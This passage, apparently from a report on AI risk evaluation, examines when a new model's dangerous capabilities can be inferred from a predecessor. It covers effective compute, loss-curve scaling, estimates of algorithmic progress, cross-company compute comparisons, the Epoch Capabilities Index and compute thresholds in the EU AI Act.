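Developers most often compare a new model with an earlier generation. This is also the comparison in which the models differ most, because developers usually change the data, the training methods and the size of the model together. Capabilities can therefore change greatly in a year. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts. Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so an average gain may be a poor guide to any one skill.

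A smaller model of the same generation allows a cleaner comparison. Balesni and colleagues say that models in a series are comparable only if they differ in nothing but size and the compute used for training or testing. In the running example, the developer could train a smaller version of Model B with the same recipe and half the compute, which is as much as Model A had. Any difference from Model A would then come from the new recipe, and any difference from Model B would come from scale. The developer could run both comparisons before Model B was finished, but it would still have to extrapolate from the smaller version to Model B.

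A new model's closest predecessor is an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, but it may lack most of the post-training. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4 added 26 percentage points on a set of agent tasks, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Other researchers express such gains as the amount of extra training compute that would produce the same improvement.

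Even late checkpoints of the same model can differ in capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI received after its first tests of the model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a rise that large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is more striking, because the newer checkpoint solved it in three of ten attempts and no model had solved it before. But ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so if the earlier checkpoint had only ten attempts, it may not have been far behind.

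### Inferring from a larger model to a smaller one

The predecessor can also be larger than the successor. Suppose the developer fully evaluates Model B, finds that it lacks the capability, and then trains Model C with the same recipe and a quarter of the compute. The developer only has to argue that Model C is no better than Model B. Inferring from a larger model to a smaller one is usually safer than the reverse, because the developer doesn't need to know how quickly capability grows with compute, and a bigger gap between the models makes the conclusion safer.

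The main exception is specialised fine-tuning. A small model fine-tuned on thousands of solved hacking exercises may outperform a larger general-purpose model without that training, so the developer should give Model B the same fine-tuning before treating its performance as an upper limit.

Distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one) can also give the small model skills that its own compute would not predict. If Model B is the teacher, Model C will probably be less capable than Model B. But if the teacher is a newer model that nobody has assessed, Model B's failure does not limit what Model C might have learned.

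Larger models do worse on some tasks, for instance because they have learned a habit that the task penalises. A smaller model can also do better across a whole field. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a forum post that compares models on five sets of hacking tasks, found that OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3. This is only one person's analysis, but it is a reason to give the smaller model at least a light test.

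A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. Suppose Model B succeeds in 5% of attempts and Model C in 2%, but Model C costs a fifth as much per attempt. If attempts are independent, ten with Model B have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. For the same price, the attacker could make 50 attempts with Model C and have a 64% chance. When an attacker can easily recognise a success, the developer should compare the models' chances of success at equal cost as well as per attempt.

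## Measuring the step between two models in effective compute

Models B and C share a training recipe, so the ratio of their training compute describes the step between them. Models A and B differ in both recipe and compute, so to argue that the step from A to B is small (premise 2), the developer has to put both differences on one scale. The usual scale is effective compute. The compute step, K, is Model B's effective compute divided by Model A's.

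### Counting training compute

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on every token of text. Its training compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is there because, for each token and each parameter, the computer does about two operations to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. If Model A has 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training compute was about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Model B could have twice that with 125 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens.

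Many current models use a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only some of the model's parameters, so N should count only those. The formula also suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. But a developer comparing two of its own models can take total compute from its training records, so the factor of 2 in the running example is fairly reliable. The factor of 1.5 for the better recipe is much harder to establish.

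### The loss curve

A pretrained model's loss measures how well the model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. To calculate it, developers take text that the model did not see in training, record the probability the model gave to each correct next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 2.10 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the correct token.

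When a developer trains larger and larger models with the same recipe, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. The constant A (unrelated to Model A) sets the size of the reducible loss, and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−a), so it falls by 3.4% if a is 0.05 and by 4.7% if a is 0.07.

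The curve holds only if the developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data at every size. A huge model trained on too little text would do worse than the curve predicts.

### Two definitions of the step

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from a better recipe. For Model B, training compute has doubled and the efficiency gain is 1.5, so K = 2 × 1.5 = 3.

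The other definition is based on performance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective May 2025) defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining by measuring performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric.

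With the loss curve, the performance definition becomes a formula. Model A lies on the curve for its own recipe, so if C_A is its training compute:

L_A − E = A × C_A^(−a)

To match Model B's loss, the old recipe would need K times as much compute:

L_B − E = A × (K × C_A)^(−a)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both A and C_A and leaves K^a on the right. Therefore:

K = ((L_A − E) / (L_B − E))^(1/a)

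Suppose Model A's loss is 2.10, Model B's is 2.08, and E is 1.70. The reducible loss has fallen 5%, from 0.40 to 0.38. If a is 0.05, K is (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8. If a is 0.07, K is about 2.1. For K to be 3, as in the running example, the reducible loss would have to fall by 5.3% if a is 0.05 and by 7.4% if a is 0.07.

The two definitions agree if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale and the developer measures everything on the same data. The developer can multiply the factors before training Model B, but usually has to estimate the efficiency gain from much smaller models. The loss formula requires Model B to be at least partly trained, but it measures the new recipe at full size and only requires extending the old recipe's curve about threefold beyond Model A. A careful developer would therefore use the multiplied figure as a forecast and check it against the loss. If the forecast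 was 3 and the loss implies 6, the new recipe is better than the developer thought, and any argument that relied on 3 needs revising.

### Why K is unstable

The exponent 1/a is large, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in K. If the true loss gap between the two models were 0.015 instead of 0.020, K would be 2.1 instead of 2.8. If it were 0.025, K would be 3.6.

Published exponents also vary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small models of a modern design and cited an earlier fit of 0.154 that used different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. The same 5% fall in reducible loss would give a K of 1.7 with the first exponent and 1.4 with the second, so the developer can't get a meaningful K by using an exponent from someone else's paper.

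The developer can't take E from published work either. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01, partly because some text is harder to predict. If the developer kept a at 0.05 but replaced its own E of 1.70 with 2.01, the reducible loss would be 0.09 for the earlier model and 0.07 for the new one, and K would be about 150.

Much of this error disappears if the developer fits E and a together, on the same training runs. The developer can measure fairly directly from those runs how much the loss falls with each doubling of compute near Model A's size. This slope depends on a multiplied by the reducible loss. Raising E lowers the reducible loss, but the new fit then raises a, and the two changes nearly cancel. For example, with E at 1.80, a would rise to about 0.067 to keep the same slope at Model A, and K would still be 2.8. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*,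 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) mostly left E out of their models because they could not estimate it well from their data, and found that this made little difference to their results.

The choice of test data is a more serious problem because careful fitting cannot remove it. Suppose the developer put much more code into Model B's training data. The reducible loss might then fall by 8% on code and only 3% on ordinary web text. With a = 0.05 for both, K would be 5.3 on code and 1.8 on web text. Averaging the two falls gives a K of about 3.1, which understates the step if the dangerous capability is hacking. The cautious choice is to calculate K separately for each relevant kind of text and use the largest value.

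Differences in data alone can be large enough to matter. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets in which most older web collections were within a factor of three in compute efficiency, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. A change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token may rise even if the model is better. Measuring loss per character avoids this problem. If some of the test text has leaked into Model B's training data, the fall in loss will overstate the model's improvement.

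All these calculations concern pretrained models. Anthropic's policy counted later gains from fine-tuning and better elicitation separately, in months of calendar time, because it had no metric for them.

### Early estimates of algorithmic progress

A developer that has not measured the efficiency gain of its new recipe may be tempted to use an industry average. The best-known one comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who collected evaluations of over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard bodies of text. They fitted a version of the loss curve with separate terms for parameters and data, assuming that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with the date of publication. After comparing about 90 variants of this statistical model, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every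 eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, or roughly 22,000 times over the whole period.

The interval was probably too narrow. Epoch AI's essay reports that a recalculation with updated data gave an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year around the same central estimate. It also points out that the model treats every developer as having equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false.

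Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. They tried alternatives in which the exponents of the loss curve could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out data about as well as the main model did, so the historical data could not show whether the assumption was correct.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that such figures depend on the performance target. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If it is hard, early methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

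### Gains that grow with scale

To test the assumption, Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. The combined modern recipe was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. A developer that estimates its recipe's efficiency by multiplying separate gains may therefore overstate K.

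They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a loss curve to each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so this advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

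The curves imply a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between parameters and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on how much compute is used, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20 times. If this is right, much of what Ho and colleagues measured as steady invention came from developers applying a few inventions at larger and larger scales.

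The exact totals are unreliable because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve is held fixed at 10^16 FLOP. They also ran no experiments on better training data. Epoch AI's essay adds that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales. But one recipe did gain on another as both were scaled up within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, so that finding does not depend on the extrapolation.

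For the running example, this means that the factor of 1.5 is only as good as the scale at which the developer measured it. Suppose it compared the two recipes on models with a thousandth of Model B's compute. If the old recipe's exponent is 0.050 and the new one's is 0.055, the efficiency gain doubles over the remaining distance:

1.5 × 1000^(0.055/0.050 − 1) ≈ 3.0

K would then be 6 instead of 3. Gundlach and colleagues found a small difference in exponents, 0.089 for older versions of the Transformer and 0.093 for newer ones, and treated the gains between them as independent of scale. That seems reasonable when the total gain is in the thousands, but over a millionfold increase in compute the difference would multiply the gain by about 1.9.

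The developer can remedy this by measuring the efficiency gain at several sizes. If the gain were 1.3 at 10^21 FLOP, 1.4 at 10^22 and 1.5 at 10^23, the developer should expect about 1.7 at Model B's 1.2 × 10^25, which would make K about 3.5. A gain that stayed at 1.5 across all three sizes would support the original figure much better.

Measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline, and so does K. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers with one fixed improvement gains about 63% a year in efficiency when LSTMs are the baseline, and nothing when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. Similarly, doubling a Transformer's compute is a step of 2 on the Transformer's own scaling curve, but a step of 2^(0.093/0.067), or about 2.6, on the LSTM's curve. Because a developer could change the apparent size of a step by choosing a different baseline, developers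 should state which one they used. Model A's recipe is the natural baseline for the predecessor argument.

### Why later estimates differ

Two studies from December 2025 put the annual gain well above the earlier figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. It then estimated how much of the rise in that score came from compute, using three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Within a family, the score rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, better recipes added about 0.297 to the score each year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

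The estimated annual gain ranged from 1 to 50 times across the families. As with the exponent a, a small change in the slope k makes a large difference. The LLaMA 2 models gave a slope of 0.20 and an annual gain of 4 times, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20 times. With a flatter slope, compute helps less, so the calculation attributes more of the observed progress to better recipes. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

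The higher estimate came from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach fixed levels of a benchmark index between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold decline, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

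Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a level that another model has already reached. Distillation from a stronger model can greatly reduce that compute. MIRI counted distilled models, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded those they could identify, because the compute of the final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. MIRI also tested reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute came from using more compute when the models were run.

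The method also adds noise. Because MIRI looked for the model that used the least compute at each level, any model whose compute was underestimated could set the trend. The rates for single levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about 2× to about 30,000× per year. Epoch AI's essay gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which implies an annual gain of 5^12, or 244 million. The median is less sensitive to such outliers. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model left it at 16 but lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method, got a median of about 10 and a range from 2 to 400, and judged the method unreliable.

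If Model B came out six months after Model A with twice the compute, the estimates would give these steps:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six months | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, central | 6 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, range | 1 to 50 | 1.0 to 7.1 | 2 to 14 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 4.0 to 7.7 | 8 to 15 |

This table could support either a developer who wanted to call the step small or a critic who wanted to call it large. Its range includes the fourfold increase that Anthropic's policy used as a trigger for full testing. Industry averages are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the developer's own recipes, but they are still useful as a check. For example, a K of 3 after six months would imply slower progress than the central or lowest values in three of the four rows suggest, and a reviewer could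 fairly ask why.

MIRI's post compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. Before post-training, the two were very close on benchmarks, so K was about 1 despite the drop in compute. After post-training, the newer model, which reasons at length before answering, was clearly better. A developer would have inferred a large step down from training compute alone, or no step from the pretrained models alone.

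## Comparing effective compute across developers

So far, Model A and Model B have come from one developer, which could look up Model A's training compute and rerun its old recipe. A company training its first frontier model has no earlier model of its own, so it would have to use a competitor's. An established company might do the same if a rival had already fully evaluated a similar model and published the results. Regulators also compare models from different companies, for example to decide which to examine first.

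An outside developer knows much less about Model A than the company that trained it. It can usually query a released model, but only with safeguards on and with little freedom to fine-tune, so a score of zero on the 60 tasks might only mean that Model A refused to attempt them. The European code requires a developer to have sufficient visibility into any model it uses for this kind of inference. The outside developer also has to estimate the step in effective compute from Model A to its own model without the other company's training records.

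### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group fills gaps in its public database of models. It prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's size and training data. If the developer has disclosed neither, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

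When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models with known compute and finds how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. These estimates are no use for the predecessor argument, because the developer would be inferring Model A's compute from its capabilities and then using that compute to predict capabilities. Epoch AI says that analyses of how benchmark scores depend on compute should exclude such estimates.

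Each entry in the database has a confidence rating that corresponds to a 90% interval. Suppose the developer knows Model B's compute exactly, has to estimate Model A's, and arrives at a K of 3. The error in Model A's compute carries straight over to K:

| Epoch AI's rating | Error either way | Range for K |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 1 to 9 |
| Likely | 10 times | 0.3 to 30 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 0.1 to 93 |

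Even with the best rating, K could be anywhere from 1, meaning no increase, to 9. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in three chance that K exceeds 4, the increase that Anthropic's policy used as a trigger for full testing. A regulator that had to estimate both models' compute, each to within a factor of 3, would have a range for K of about 0.6 to 14 if the errors were independent. These ranges also assume that the efficiency of both recipes is known, which is even less likely between companies than within one.

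Leading closed models usually fall towards the bottom of the table. Epoch AI classes its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative because it had to infer the hardware and training time from second-hand reports. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in late November, tracks spending and chip capacity but gives no training compute for any closed model of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity used by each of five leading developers, but a company's total does not show how much went into one model.

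Press reports allow only a rough estimate of training compute, too uncertain to support a safety argument. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If the chips were Nvidia GB200s, each could perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A 90-day run at 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would then use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A 120-day run at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers would use about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times as much. The uncertainty is larger still because the report could be wrong, the chips could be a different kind, or they could have spent part of the time on other work.

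### Private baselines and incomparable losses

Companies could publish effective compute, but their figures would not be comparable. If two developers each announce a model with four times the effective compute of its last one, each has measured the increase from its own previous model, on its own data. The two figures therefore can't be used to work out how far apart the companies' models are.

Losses per token are not directly comparable when developers use different tokenisers. In the last section, Model A's loss of 2.10 and Model B's of 2.08 gave a K of about 2.8. Suppose that Model A's developer instead uses longer tokens, averaging 4.4 bytes of text rather than 4.0, and reports a loss of 2.31 for the same model on the same text. Putting 2.31 into the formula for K gives about 13,000. Dividing each loss by the bytes per token, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits, gives 0.757 bits per byte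 for Model A and 0.750 for Model B, so the models are still close.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which carries the same information as loss, and use it to set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own values. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives losses (log-perplexities) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI measured these on company code it had kept out of training.

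One other company, Microsoft, has reported a comparable figure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who gave 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and put it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI gave it access to the test text. Suleyman suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte and would need different test data.

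Even with a common unit, the choice of test text would affect the comparison. A model trained on a lot of code resembling OpenAI's will score better on OpenAI's test than an equally capable model that wasn't. Loss also doesn't capture capability gains from post-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite nearly three years of progress between them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, Pachocki acknowledges in his post that perplexity does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and that reasoning at length makes models more capable without lowering perplexity.

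Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid several of these difficulties. If Model A were one, Model B's developer could measure both models' losses on the same text, fine-tune Model A and run the 60 tasks on it without relying on the other company. An open-weight model is therefore a better outside predecessor than a slightly closer match that the developer can only query. Outsiders already run dangerous-capability tests on open-weight models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

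### When one of the models is distilled

Even an exact figure for training compute can understate a distilled model's capabilities, because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose another company used 10^24 FLOP to train Model B on the outputs of a model that took 10^26 FLOP. A regulator comparing its training compute with Model A's 6 × 10^24 FLOP would conclude that Model B was less capable, when it might be much more capable. Ho and colleagues note that large amounts of synthetic training data can distort the comparison in the same way.

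If Model A is the distilled one, the compute ratio overstates the step to Model B instead of understating it, because Model A is unusually strong for its compute. Overstating the step may do little harm, but Model A's failures may also be less informative. A teacher with safeguards will refuse many dangerous requests, so a student could learn the teacher's general skills without much of its knowledge of weapons or hacking. If Model B's developer trained it from scratch to the same general level on less filtered data, Model B might be able to do things that Model A could not.

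Outsiders often can't tell whether a closed model was distilled. A developer using a competitor's model as the predecessor should ask whether that model was distilled, and treat the lack of an answer as a reason to distrust the compute ratio.

### A common capability score

Instead of comparing what went into the models, a developer can compare their results on ordinary benchmarks. Companies publish many of these, but two models have often taken different tests, and an old model may have scored 0% on a test that a new one finds easy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues place models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

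score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and is lower if a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose Model A was tested only on benchmark X and Model B only on benchmark Y, and each scored 50%. If other models' results indicate that Y is 0.3 units harder than X, Model B must be 0.3 units more capable than Model A. With a slope of 4, Model B should score σ(4 × 0.3) = σ(1.2), or about 77%, on benchmark X.

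Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 published and in-house scores. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The formula uses only the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding the same amount to all of them would not change the fit. Stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match would not change it either. To fix the scale, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, even though Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

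The score also predicts results outside the data it was fitted to. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested and keeping the rest for checking. The score explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), while the median single benchmark explained 62%.

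A gap between two scores also gives an estimate of K. In the last section, capability rose by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so:

K = exp((C_B − C_A) / k)

With the average k of 0.168, a K of 3 corresponds to a gap of about 0.185. If k were between 0.12 and 0.20, as in the three Llama families, the same gap would imply a K between 2.5 and 4.7. This range is much narrower than 1 to 9, and it includes gains from post-training and distillation that are not counted in the compute figures.

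But the scores have errors too. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models, from several companies, all scored within about 0.2 of each other, so a threefold step would have been nearly as large as the whole spread. If each company had tested its model with different prompts and tools, those differences alone might have produced an error of 0.1, which changes K by a factor of 1.8. Large gaps are also hard to convert to K. The gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a K of about 500 with the average slope, but the slopes of the three families give values from 190 to 6,300.

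A developer also cannot mix scores from different versions of the index. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe how Anthropic adapted the method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones. To compare its model with a competitor's, a developer should run the same public benchmarks on both, in the same way.

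### Equal scores and unequal dangers

Two models can have the same general score but different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one dominant dimension in the benchmark data. The second-largest dimension, which it calls Claudiness, combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

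These differences persist in current models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the public ECI, which uses a different scale, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra 167 to 164. Someone using Astra as the predecessor for Fable would have expected Fable to be slightly weaker, and would have been wrong about software engineering, the field closest to hacking.

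It is much less clear how well the general score predicts cyber or biology results. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and the closest thing to a test of prediction, METR's time horizon, mostly concerns software and reasoning tasks. The formula had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. If scores on such a benchmark had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across models, the typical error would be about 11 points, or six or seven of the 60 tasks in the running example. An error about 1.5 times that size would be enough for Model B to reach the threshold of 30 tasks after a prediction of 20. The real error would probably be larger, because Ho and colleagues calculated R² on the same results they used to fit the formula.

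Recent experience in cybersecurity does not settle the matter either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on the ECI, only four points below Astra, yet OpenAI placed Sol at High and could not rule out Critical for Astra. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November, eight points above Astra. The ECI may have tracked cyber ability quite well if Sol was already close to Critical, but nobody could have used the four-point difference to work out where the threshold lay.

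A developer can check this for the capability it cares about. For every model that has both a general score and results on the dangerous-capability tests, it can plot one against the other and see how far individual models fall from the trend line. If models with nearly equal general scores solve anywhere from five to 25 of the 60 tasks, the developer needs a margin at least that wide. If every model scores zero on the tasks, the plot can't show how the two are related. Ho and colleagues face the same problem with the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. They think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make a dangerous task look further out of reach than it is.

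### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The doubts about comparing companies are part of a wider argument about whether training compute is a useful measure of risk. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work well. Grok 4, released a year later, seemed to support her. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

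Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the case from how companies train models to what people do with them afterwards. They argue that a growing share of progress comes from "non-model gains", such as longer reasoning, better scaffolds, and access to restricted data or equipment. One technique for combining many attempts helped a model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Two companies' models trained with equal effective compute may therefore differ in capability in use if the companies' customers have different tools and budgets.

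Defenders of compute claim less than critics sometimes suggest. Epoch AI regards training compute as a useful proxy for capability, and a regulator can use it to choose which models to examine without assuming that it measures danger precisely. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Even Goemans and colleagues want to add other forms of oversight to model assessment, not replace it.

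The European Union's AI Act uses compute in this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In the running example, Model B is just above that threshold at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Model A is below it at 6 × 10^24. But an outsider whose estimate for Model A was accurate only to within a factor of 3 could not be sure it was below the threshold, since the true figure might be as high as 1.8 × 10^25.

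A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* had assumed that the rules would apply to about 5–15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon cover many models that were not among the most advanced, and asked the Commission to raise it, let companies contest the presumption, or consider measures of capability. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also studies thresholds that move with the largest training run, which would keep the number of covered models smaller but require a good estimate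 of that run's compute.

Both sides can be right, because errors in estimating compute have different consequences when selecting models for testing than when exempting them from it. If a regulator uses compute to select models for examination, an overestimate leads to an unnecessary examination, and the regulator can set the threshold low to catch most of the models that matter. In the predecessor argument, a small compute ratio is a reason to skip an examination, so an underestimate could let a dangerous model through untested. With a range of 1 to 9, the developer of Model B should therefore check whether its argument would still hold if K were 9.

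## Predicting task performance from compute

If K were 9, the argument about Model B would depend on how many more tasks a model solves after a ninefold step. Under Premise 3, this gain is predictable and leaves Model B below 30 solved tasks. To support that premise, the developer needs a scaling trend for the capability itself, not just a loss curve, because the threshold is a number of solved tasks.

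### From compute to loss to success

Most forecasts have two stages. The developer fits a loss curve to smaller models and reads off the loss to expect at the successor's compute. It then fits a curve from loss to the share of tasks solved. This curve is S-shaped, because success stays near zero while the loss is high, rises steeply through the middle and levels off near 100%. A simple version is:

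success = σ(s × (H − L))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the last section, L is the model's loss, H is the loss at which a model solves half of the tasks, and s sets how steep the curve is.

The loss forecast is the more reliable stage, because loss has little noise and falls smoothly. To forecast success, the developer must estimate H and s from a few models' scores on a limited set of tasks. Suppose Model A's true success rate is 4.9%, the upper bound from its 60 failures, and its loss is 2.10. A gentle curve with H at 2.03 and a steep one with H at 2.08 both pass through that point. If the developer correctly forecasts a loss of 2.08 for Model B, the gentle curve gives a success rate of 11% and the steep one gives 50%.

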